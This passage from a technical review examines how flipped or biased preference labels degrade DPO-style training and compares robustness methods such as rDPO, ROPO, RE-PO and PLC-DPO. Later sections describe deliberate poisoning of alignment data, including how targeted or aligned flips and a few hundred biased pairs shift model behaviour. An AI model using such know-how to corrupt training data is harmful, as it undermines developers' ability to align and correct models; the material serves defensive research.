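Apart from Trim-K, methods that reduce the influence of individual pairs mostly do so using the policy's own margin, so they cannot distinguish a flipped label from a correct one that contradicts what the policy has learned. Suppose longer answers to history questions are usually more accurate, but one long answer contains an invented quotation and a rater correctly prefers the short one. If the policy favours long answers by a margin of 4, DPO gives this label a weight of 0.98 and learns from the exception, while Hölder-DPO gives it a weight of 0.0019 and hardly learns from it.

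Fujisawa and colleagues say that their approach treats the majority's opinion as the target and deviations from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or teaching a model to follow instructions, but potentially harmful in discussions where minority views should count.

Filtering can also discard many labels that nobody flipped. In one test with deliberately flipped labels, Liang and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs with the largest ROPO losses were flipped, compared with about 34% under the DPO loss. Even with ROPO, the other 40% had kept their original labels. Liang and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information by sampling new answers to the discarded prompts. They pair each new answer with the original ones, label the original as preferred, and add the pair with the lowest loss. This keeps the prompt in the dataset, but the policy already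 fits that pair better than the other candidates, so it may learn little from it.

The methods also depend on what the policy learns first. All margins are 0 at the start of training, however confident the reference model is about an answer, so they contain no evidence about which labels are wrong. If most errors are random, the correct labels dominate early training and the flipped ones soon stand out. If raters share a bias, correct labels can stand out instead. In the earlier example of raters who favour GPT-4, its answers won 64% of the recorded comparisons. A policy that learns to favour GPT-4's style will contradict the other 36% of labels, all of which are correct. A redescending loss would discount those labels, and RW-DPO could reverse them.

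Luo and colleagues' model gives the recorded labels the same probability if one reverses every preference and replaces every reliability $w$ with $1-w$. The initial DPO fit therefore has to determine which of the two versions training approaches. They prove that their method finds the right preferences in a linear model even if a fixed share of labels is wrong, but only if the initial fit already points in the right direction.

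One response is to make less drastic corrections. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the policy's margin to decide whether to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied, so a label on a close pair need not count as either right or wrong. They also checked whether the method merely confirms its own earlier judgements, and reported that its decisions remained stable. Stable decisions can still be wrong, though, because a policy that has learned a shared bias could make the same mistakes consistently.

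Better training cannot fully solve the problem if each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues prove this for a judge who knows every true preference probability and considers a flip as likely as a correct label. If 60% of raters would prefer one answer, the judge is still wrong 40% of the time about whether a label was flipped. For a 90% preference, the error rate is 10%. Identifying every flipped label in a large dataset requires true margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, the margin must be about 9.2, which corresponds to a 99.99% preference.

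## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

In a real preference dataset, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so researchers create wrong labels. They take labels they treat as clean, swap the preferred and rejected answers in a known fraction of the pairs, and train on the result. They then score the policy against a standard the flips have not affected, such as held-out original labels, a language model judge, or the reward model that produced the labels.

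### Film reviews with 40% flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on gpt2-large, a small language model. The model continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which is close to 1 for a positive review. Four continuations of each opening gave six pairs. The researchers dropped pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training and flipped 40% of the labels. They then trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. The table shows the mean reward of the resulting reviews.

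| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

DPO's final rewards have a standard deviation of 0.32, almost exactly what it would be if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and the other 12% scored 0. The flipped labels therefore seem to have made the policy write a negative review about one time in eight, rather than making every review slightly less positive.

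rDPO matched training on clean labels, even though at 40% flips its correction relies on large opposing pushes that nearly cancel. This task is unusually favourable to it. Almost all pairs reward the same feature, positive sentiment, so thousands of labels act on one shared direction and the random errors average out. The 0.1 threshold also removed the closest comparisons. The result confirms that the correction can work when its assumptions hold, but a small model on a one-feature task is weak evidence about general assistants.

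Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested rDPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without flipping any labels. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave rDPO the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. cDPO used the same 10% without a search of its own, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The 10% rate is well below the 25% or more that others have estimated for this dataset, so it is better treated as a tuned setting than as an estimate of the noise.

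### What the 30-point figure measures

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the noise rate from 5% to 50% in five-point steps. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and replying in Anthropic's helpful dialogues. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, grouped them at random into four pairs, and labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They treated the reward model's labels as correct, and also used it to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's.

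Their abstract reports that ten percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this applies only at the top of the range. Above 40% noise, ten more points lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, such as when a developer's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the drop is less than ten points. Liang and colleagues repeat the 30-point figure without this condition, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, similarly describe drops of "tens of percentage points".

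The theory predicts the steep decline near 50%, because the average strength of the correct signal is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. Going from 20% to 30% flips reduces the signal by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, but going from 40% to 50% removes it entirely. At 45% noise, the trained policies still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, they lost to it more often than they won.

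Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two other kinds of noise. In the uncertain model, errors are more common on close pairs. The other model adds a normally distributed error to each answer's reward, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. At the same overall noise rate, the effects of the three did not differ significantly. This is somewhat surprising, because random flips also affect pairs with large quality gaps, where a wrong label should harm the policy more. One possible reason is that the pairs came from a single model and were often close in quality, so few of the flipped pairs had large gaps.

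The settings needed for the uncertain model support this. With an omega of 1, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no extra noise, about 21% of the labels on TL;DR and 29% of those on the dialogues already disagree with the reward model (both figures are interpolated from the reported settings). Much of the "noise" in this experiment is therefore the disagreement one would expect between honest raters.

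The kind of noise did matter for filtering. Gao and colleagues removed pairs on which the reward model's confidence fell below a threshold. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, an 80% threshold improved the win rate at every noise level, although it discarded more than half of the data. When labels were flipped at random, filtering did not help, because pairs on which the model was confident were as likely to have flipped labels as any others. A 99% threshold made results worse in all cases because too little data remained. Filtering would probably help less in practice, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels and judged the outcome, and developers have no such perfect standard.

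### Llama-3.1-8B under heavy noise

Im and Li found much more resistance to flipped labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, in which the right answer depends on whether the statement expresses a certain behaviour. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained all of the model's parameters for two passes over the data, and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured the share of held-out statements for which the model ranked the two answers correctly.

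Accuracy on one behaviour, willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), stayed close to its level with clean labels over a wide range of flip rates and dropped steeply only near 50%. Accuracy on the other, a desire to remove safety precautions, began to fall at a much lower flip rate and declined in a nearly straight line. The same pattern appeared with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and also when label errors were more common on uncertain statements.

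Im and Li attribute the difference to separation, which they measure as the distance between the model's average internal representations of statements that do and do not express the behaviour. The table shows the values for three models.

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

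The models' resistance to noise follows the same order, with the 3B model the most fragile and the instruction-tuned one the most robust. Above a certain separation, further increases helped only slightly. With only three models and two behaviours tested, other causes are possible. For example, the instruction-tuned model may simply have learned more about the task. But the explanation is supported by a simulation in which Im and Li trained a linear model on artificial points in 512 dimensions and changed only how tightly the points clustered or how many there were. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there was more data.

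They suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-robust loss if separation is low. The measurement takes little compute, but the experiments don't show what value counts as low for ordinary conversations.

### Why the studies disagree

Both sets of curves decline slowly at moderate flip rates and faster near 50%, so part of the disagreement comes from which end of the curve people quote. The rest has several plausible causes, which Liang and colleagues' tests of ROPO help to separate. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two 7B models. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with fixed baselines, which were the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR and an older OpenAI model's outputs for the other tasks. The table shows win rates on TL;DR and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

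| Model and data | DPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flips | ROPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 91.1, 88.6, 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 79.0, 77.8, 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 56.2, 54.0 | 68.9, 69.4, 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 78.8, 78.0, 79.2 |

The choice of opponent affects how large the damage looks. Between 20% and 40% flips, DPO with Mistral-7B lost 3.5 points on UltraFeedback and 7.2 points on TL;DR, which suggests that summaries suffered twice as much. In log-odds, however, the falls are 0.27 and 0.29. The policy was winning easily on UltraFeedback, and near 90% a given loss of quality changes fewer outcomes than it does near 50%. (The 90.6% for DPO without flips is a published score for another team's model, so the first fall in that row may partly reflect differences in training.)

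More passes through the data made noise more harmful. Without added flips, a second pass raised DPO's win rate for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate fell between the first and third passes, from 42.4% to 39.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 56.8% to 48.6% for Mistral-7B. DPO will therefore appear more robust in a study that stops after one pass than in one that continues.

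Memorisation is a likely reason. Liang and colleagues observed that under DPO, the losses of flipped and correct pairs became more alike as training went on, so the policy was apparently fitting the wrong labels one by one. If it had learned only the general pattern, flipped pairs would have kept high losses while correct pairs improved. Wrong labels are easier to fit individually with TL;DR summaries, each of which has its own wording, than with a behaviour for which every statement points in one of two directions.

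The studies also use different measures. Im and Li measure ranking accuracy, which doesn't change when margins shrink as long as they stay positive, whereas a win rate depends on the answers the policy generates. The quality of generated answers could therefore fall considerably without affecting Im and Li's curves.

Gao and colleagues, who used a beta of 0.5 by default, found that raising it generally did not reduce the damage from flipped labels, even though a higher beta holds the policy closer to the reference model. In some of the TL;DR tests, it lowered the win rate. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. Both measures limit what the model learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones. The same beta has different effects under DPO and IPO, so tuning it for one may put the other at a disadvantage in a comparison.

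### Where ROPO's gains come from

ROPO combines a flatter loss, the removal of high-loss pairs, and new answers sampled for the discarded prompts. Liang and colleagues added these parts one at a time for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
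| Loss, filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

They describe filtering as the most effective part, but at 40% flips the loss added 3.7 points and filtering only another 1.7, while the new answers lowered the score by 0.4. Without added flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO. One would expect such a drop from a method that discounts surprising labels, since some of them are correct. The new answers more than made up for this drop.

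This matters for the much larger gains on TL;DR, where ROPO led DPO by 16 points with Mistral-7B and 22 points with Llama-2-7B before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues interpret this lead as a sign that the original dataset contains many errors. They may be right, but the new answers could also have helped for reasons unrelated to noise, and there is no similar breakdown for TL;DR. The stability of ROPO's scores as more labels are flipped is better evidence of robustness than its lead over DPO.

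### RE-PO: estimating how reliable each rater is

RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, treats the correctness of each label as an unknown to estimate during training. Each rater has a reliability $\eta$ (eta), the estimated share of their labels that are correct. The method combines it with the policy's own probability for the recorded label, $\sigma(m)$, to get the probability that this particular label is correct:

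$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

It then trains on a soft label of $w$ and moves each rater's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels. For example, if a rater with a reliability of 0.9 gives a label that the policy contradicts by a margin of 4, $w$ is 0.14.

In DPO, a low $w$ greatly weakens the push towards the recorded answer but doesn't reverse it, as long as the rater's reliability $\eta$ is above ½. Cao and colleagues write that a low $w$ reverses the direction of training for that pair, which is incorrect under this condition. The push is $w - \sigma(m)$, and $w$ is always larger than $\sigma(m)$ when $\eta$ exceeds ½. In the example, the push is $0.14 - 0.02 = 0.12$, compared with 0.98 under ordinary DPO. The method's weight also falls back to zero when the policy and the label contradict each other extremely. The method is therefore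 safer than their description suggests when the policy is wrong and the rater is right.

RE-PO's main results come from data without added flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general instructions, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. These datasets don't identify raters, so the method treated all labels as coming from one rater. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified human raters, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

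The seven-point gain depends on the starting reliability. With Mistral-7B, a value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, but 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%. Cao and colleagues used 0.9 in their main comparison, and they had compared these values on the same benchmark. A developer who guessed a different value might gain only two or three points.

Artificial flips were used only to check whether the method recovers a rater's reliability. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was trained on copies of UltraFeedback with different flip rates, and the reliability estimates closely followed the actual agreement with GPT-4o's labels. When one of two simulated raters became noisier, the method lowered its estimate of that rater's reliability and left the other's almost unchanged. These results show that the estimation works in a simple case, but they don't measure how well the resulting policy writes.

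### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, mixes three actions for each pair: reinforcing the label, reversing it and pulling the margin towards zero. To choose the mixture, it standardises the pair's margin:

$$z = \frac{m - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the average margin and its spread. A high $z$ favours reinforcement, a low one favours reversal, and a value near zero favours a tie. Training starts with ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections, which are stronger when one of the three actions clearly dominates.

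Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with the pair's label. For example, if the average margin is 3 and the spread is 1.5, a pair with a margin of 1.5 has a $z$ of −1. This may explain why the method treats too many labels as flipped. In a test that corrupted the labels of difficult pairs, the average reversal weight was 0.27 when 5% of the labels were corrupted and 0.47 at 30%. The weights were still informative, since at 20% corruption a flipped pair had a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

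Cho and colleagues tested flip rates from 5% to 30% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained without added flips:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49 | 47 | 35 | 27 |
| Dr. DPO | 51 | 46 | 43 | 34 |
| RE-PO | 47 | 48 | 41 | 39 |
| ROPO | 56 | 55 | 65 | 57 |
| PLC-DPO | 67 | 66 | 71 | 62 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO tolerate flipped labels much better than the other methods, and even with 30% of labels flipped, both beat a policy trained on the original labels. Each win rate has a standard error of about five points because this benchmark, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts, so ROPO's apparent improvement at 20% flips is probably due to chance. Without added flips, PLC-DPO did better on Vicuna than on any of the other six benchmarks, and it lost to DPO on two of those. The comparison leaves out DPO trained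 on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show whether rDPO or Dr. DPO did better than plain DPO would have.

The option to treat a pair as tied seems most useful when many pairs are tied. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores. At 30%, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, and RE-PO won 51.6%. On ordinary data, removing the tie option reduced performance by 1.4 points on average, while removing the option to reverse labels reduced it by 7.4.

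### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues use a small additional network to set each pair's weight from the policy's implicit rewards for the two answers. Its inputs are the difference between these rewards (the margin) and their sum, which may indicate whether both answers are good or bad. During training, they make a trial update to the policy, apply the translation check to the updated policy, and adjust the network to make the policy's preferences more consistent. The check uses only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% confident.

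They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. GPT-5.1 then compared their method's answers to 800 prompts with those of DPO trained at the same flip rate. With 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, their method won 62%, 61% and 61% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65%, 74% and 41% on Anthropic's dialogues. The 41% is still a clear advantage, because DPO won 17% and the rest were ties.

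The learned weights show how well the network recognised flipped labels:

| Data and flip rate | Average weight, unflipped pairs | Average weight, flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogues, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogues, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the network hardly distinguished the two groups, yet the method still beat DPO, so most of its advantage there must come from something else. Weighting every pair by about one half has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The policy may therefore have benefited from learning less from very noisy data.

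Qu and colleagues replaced the network with a fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$, a much simpler method that did nearly as well in some settings. It gives pairs the same relative importance as Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$. On TL;DR with 30% of labels flipped, the fixed weight won 61.5% of comparisons and the network won 61.1%, but with 40% flipped, the fixed weight won 49% and the network 61%. The network was also sensitive to its confidence threshold. On TL;DR with 20% flipped, its win rate was 62% with a threshold of 60%, but fell to 55% with a threshold of 55% and to 51% with a threshold of 70%. Dr. DPO won 55% in the same setting.

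Clean labels did not consistently improve results. When the network learned from a small set of trusted preferences instead of translated prompts, it did slightly better on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped (63% against 61%) but worse on the dialogues with 20% flipped (59% against 65%). Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

PORT's token weights can limit the damage from a flipped label. But a flip reverses the direction of the update for every token in both answers, so the weights cannot correct it unless they become negative. Uniform random flips cannot show whether Xu and colleagues' model detects content-dependent flip rates, because every pair is equally likely to be flipped. Testing this requires data in which some kinds of pairs have more label errors than others.

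### Baselines that change rank

The same method can look strong in one paper and weak in another. The table gives a strong and a weak result for each of five methods. Figures are win rates except where the table gives a reward.

| Method | Better than DPO | Worse than DPO |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Liang and colleagues: 43% against 35% (Llama-2-7B, TL;DR, 40% flips) | Qu and colleagues: 11% wins, 26% losses (same model, task and flip rate) |
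| IPO | Liang and colleagues: 52% against 35% (same setting) | Qu and colleagues: 11% wins, 24% losses (same setting) |
| rDPO | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues: reward of 0.99 against 0.88 (film reviews, 40% flips) | Cao and colleagues: 37% against 41% (Llama-3-8B, no added flips) |
| RE-PO | Cao and colleagues: 44% against 41% (Llama-3-8B, no added flips) | Cho and colleagues: behind on six of seven benchmarks (Qwen2.5-7B, no added flips) |
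| ROPO | Liang and colleagues: 79% against 35% (Llama-2-7B, TL;DR, 40% flips) | Cho and colleagues: 47% on average over 57 tests on four datasets |

The results for cDPO and IPO are the most puzzling, because the two tests used the same model, task and flip rate. Length of training may explain them. Qu and colleagues trained for one pass with few adjustable parameters, which gives DPO little chance to memorise flipped labels. DPO's 35% in Liang and colleagues' test equals its score after two passes. cDPO and IPO limit the margin, which protects a policy trained long enough to memorise errors but may hold back one trained only briefly. This explanation is a guess, because the judges and opponents also differed.

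ROPO's rank varies even within Cho and colleagues' paper. It came second to PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, with an average of 59.6% against 60.7%, but its average over all four datasets was the lowest of the six robust methods. In one test it won only 13% of comparisons with DPO. The baseline that the paper calls rDPO may not be Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method, because the paper cites Park and colleagues (2024) for it, and a version of DPO that penalises length has almost the same name.

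Authors also tend to know their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the baselines. Developers can therefore trust repeated findings more than any one ranking of the remedies. One such finding is that ordinary DPO performs worse as more labels are flipped.

### What random flips leave out

In these experiments, each flip is usually independent of the others and of the answers' content, unlike the errors of raters who share a bias. A method that withstands 40% random flips may therefore still fail when a bias affects 10% of the labels in the same direction. Tests that place the errors on close pairs are more realistic, but those errors don't favour any kind of answer either.

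Researchers also know the flip rate, which makes it easier to choose settings such as rDPO's assumed rate. Liang and colleagues attribute rDPO's modest results in their tests partly to the difficulty of setting this rate correctly. With real data, developers must choose such settings using labels that contain the same errors as the training set.

The largest policies in these tests have eight billion parameters. Larger models may separate good and bad answers more clearly, which would make them more robust, but they can also memorise individual labels more easily. Im and Li's comparison of a 3B and an 8B model supports the idea that larger models are more robust, though only for short tasks and two passes of training.

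Finally, the "clean" labels already contain errors. If a share $a$ is wrong at the start and researchers flip a random share $\varepsilon$, the total error rate is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-a)$$

because some flips correct labels that were wrong. With 25% errors at the start, flipping 20% of the labels gives an error rate of 35%, and flipping 40% gives 45%. A nominal 40% can therefore be close to the point at which labels carry no information. This may be why Qu and colleagues' network could no longer recognise flipped labels in Anthropic's dialogues at that rate. It also means that the zero point on these curves is not a noise-free policy, so the curves can understate the total damage from noise.

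Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reward model to define the correct labels, but their policy then scores higher for agreeing with that model, even where the model's labels don't match what people want.

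## Experiments with small, concentrated corruption

Label errors with a common cause, such as a rater's liking for lists, push the policy in the same direction, so a few of them may do more harm than many unrelated ones.

### Scattered and aligned flips

Suppose the answers in 1,000 pairs differ only in accuracy and length. The better answer is always one unit more accurate. It is one unit longer in half of the pairs and one unit shorter in the other half, so the feature difference $v$ is $(1, 1)$ in 500 pairs and $(1, -1)$ in the rest. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of ½, so flipping a pair's label subtracts its $v$ from the combined push on the policy. The table leaves out the factor beta.

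| Labels | Push towards accuracy | Push towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | 0 |
| 50 random flips | 450 | about ±7 |
| 50 flips where the shorter answer had won | 450 | +50 |

If 5,000 of 100,000 pairs are flipped, the push towards accuracy weakens by 10% whether the flips are random or aligned. The random flips' effects on length mostly cancel, leaving a remainder that grows with the square root of their number, here about 70 times the effect of one flip. The aligned flips' effects add up in full, to 5,000 times that effect.

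The aligned flips also change where training ends. If 90% of the original labels favour the more accurate answer, training on them gives both kinds of pair a margin of 2.20. Fifty random flips lower both margins to about 1.82, so length still has no effect. Fifty aligned flips lower only the margin of the pairs with a shorter correct answer, to 1.39, so an extra unit of length adds 0.41 to the margin in favour of the longer answer. At a beta of 0.1, this multiplies the odds that the model gives the longer of two equally accurate answers by 58. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that reward models are likely to learn such directional errors.

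Yang and colleagues compared scattered label flips with chosen ones. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, using 384 fixed features from a small text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a stress test, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on the original labels, using each policy's probabilities for 100 candidate answers per prompt. A divergence of zero means that the policies agree exactly.

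Random flips produced a deviation of 0.041. Flipping the pairs with the largest gradient shifts produced a deviation of 0.155. Flipping pairs chosen so that their shifts added up towards a particular policy produced 0.289, seven times as much as random flips.

Direction explains only part of the difference. In 22% of the pairs, a flip has no effect because the two answers have identical features, probably because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and answer together, so a long prompt leaves no room for the answer. Random flips often land on these pairs, while the targeted flips do not. The targeted flips also fall disproportionately on pairs with large shifts, with 42% of them in the top 30%.

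### A few hundred pairs about lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested much smaller shares of biased data. Their base dataset was about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different scores. They removed examples that contained the format under study, then added pairs whose answers differed only in that format, with the formatted answer labelled as preferred. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B for one pass and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. A reward model with no format bias would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

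| Added share | Approximate number of pairs | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | – |

The first 100 pairs produced most of the change for lists. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the later increases are less certain. For bold text, the largest change came between 250 and 500 pairs.

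These small shares had large effects partly because no other labels opposed them. The added pairs made up 0.7% of the dataset but almost all of its evidence about lists. The two answers in each pair also differed only in format, so the gradients pointed almost entirely towards the format. Zhang and colleagues added new pairs, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if 0.7% of existing labels were flipped. In an ordinary dataset, other comparisons might oppose the added pairs or reinforce them. A reward model trained on data that still included formatted answers preferred lists 92.5% of the time, even though nobody had added biased pairs.

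Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train policies with DPO. For each of 59,000 prompts, they sampled five answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The starting model already used lists and bold text often, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model that had seen no added pairs. The added pairs therefore caused only part of the increase. Bold text increased most with the reward model trained on extra bold examples.

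Repeated rounds of training increased the bias further. Zhang and colleagues started from a model with weaker format habits, split 60,000 prompts into three rounds, and sampled new answers from the current policy in each. After one round of 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 at once, and later rounds increased the bias. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, also produced more bias than one-round DPO. They explain that a policy can raise its score more easily by changing the format than by improving the content. Each round also replaced the reference model, which allowed the policy to move further from its starting point.

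Deleting all pairs with formatted answers removed 57% of the dataset and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for lists to 53% and for bold text to 50.5%, while accuracy on the difficult comparisons was 72.8%. They had to group the formatted examples for the penalty to work on rare formats, because most training batches otherwise contained none. The method also requires developers to know which formats to look for.

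### When correct labels push back

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped existing labels instead of adding pairs. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpful dialogues and marked the longer answer as preferred in a fifth of them, which reversed 984 labels (6.56% of the total). A reward model based on Llama-3-8B and trained on the altered labels correctly ranked 49.9% of test pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, compared with 58.5% after training on the original labels.

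The fall of about 9 points is much smaller than the 26.5-point effect of 500 added list pairs. The two measures differ, but a smaller effect is to be expected here because roughly 3,900 unflipped labels still favoured the shorter answer. The reward model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of all test pairs, so the result may not carry over to a model that had learned the task. In a second test, flipping 4.17% of labels towards sycophantic answers lowered accuracy on pairs with a less sycophantic preferred answer from 62.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only 12 test pairs.

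Min and colleagues also tried to find the flipped labels. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training pair worsened the reward model's performance on trusted examples in which the shorter answer was better. A flipped pair had a higher estimate than an unflipped one 80% of the time. Ranking pairs by the reward model's confidence in their labels achieved only 62%, so robust losses that rely on the policy's margin may also identify flipped labels poorly.

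At the threshold that caught 80% of the flipped labels, even the better method also flagged about a third of the unflipped ones, so only one in seven flagged labels was actually flipped. Fifty trusted examples were enough, but they had to target the right bias and resemble the training data. With trusted examples from another dataset, the share of flipped labels it caught fell from 80% to 62%.

The amount of opposing evidence may also explain why estimates of how much corrupted data is harmful differ so widely. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), an early study of deliberate corruption under DPO, found that corrupting about 0.5% of the data was enough to change behaviour in narrow circumstances, but changing behaviour in general took about 25%, even with carefully selected pairs. A general change has to overcome the correct labels in most of the dataset, rather than the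 few that oppose a narrow change.

Models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to such corruption. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data in which 3% to 5% of pairs had been consistently corrupted. In one set of tests, the frequency of the unwanted behaviour rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

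Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal share of corrupted data can have a substantial effect, but their fitted curves suggest a more gradual one. Each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplied the frequency of the behaviour by about 2 to 6, so very small shares had little effect and the increase became steep only at several per cent.

They also compared three losses on one model. The average damage was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, whose correction assumes random flips. It fell to 22.7 with IPO, but the IPO policy also differed more from one trained on clean data when given ordinary prompts.

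### Can a few labels matter by themselves?

The large effects in these experiments came from groups of labels that agreed with one another, or from flipped labels on pairs with large gradients. None of the experiments shows a single stray label changing a trained policy.

A handful of comparisons can change a ranking when the top models are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. They used an influence-function approximation to select the most influential votes, removed them and refitted the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first.

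The order changed because the leading models had almost equal scores, so a tiny shift in those scores was enough to swap them. Similarly, if a policy gives two answers almost equal probability, a tiny shift in those probabilities could change which answer is most probable.

### When trimming helps

Yang and colleagues compared Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K on the same SHP test, with 30% of the labels flipped. Trim-K removes the pairs with the largest possible gradient shifts, while Soft-Trim-K only reduces their weight. The table shows the deviation from clean training. The penalty in this test is quadratic in how far the parameters move from the reference model.

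| Method | Random flips | Largest gradient shifts | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

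Hard trimming is clearly better when the flips are on the pairs with the largest shifts, because it then removes every flipped label. The remaining deviation of 0.018 comes from losing the training signal those pairs would have provided with correct labels. With random flips, the two versions are about equally good and hardly better than DPO.

Against targeted flips, both versions do worse than no defence. Hard trimming lowers the share of flipped labels from 30% to 25%, but it also removes about 28,000 correct labels with large gradients that were counteracting the remaining flips. The penalty works much better, lowering DPO's deviation from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowers it only to 0.118. However, the penalty alone causes a deviation of 0.069 when no labels are flipped.

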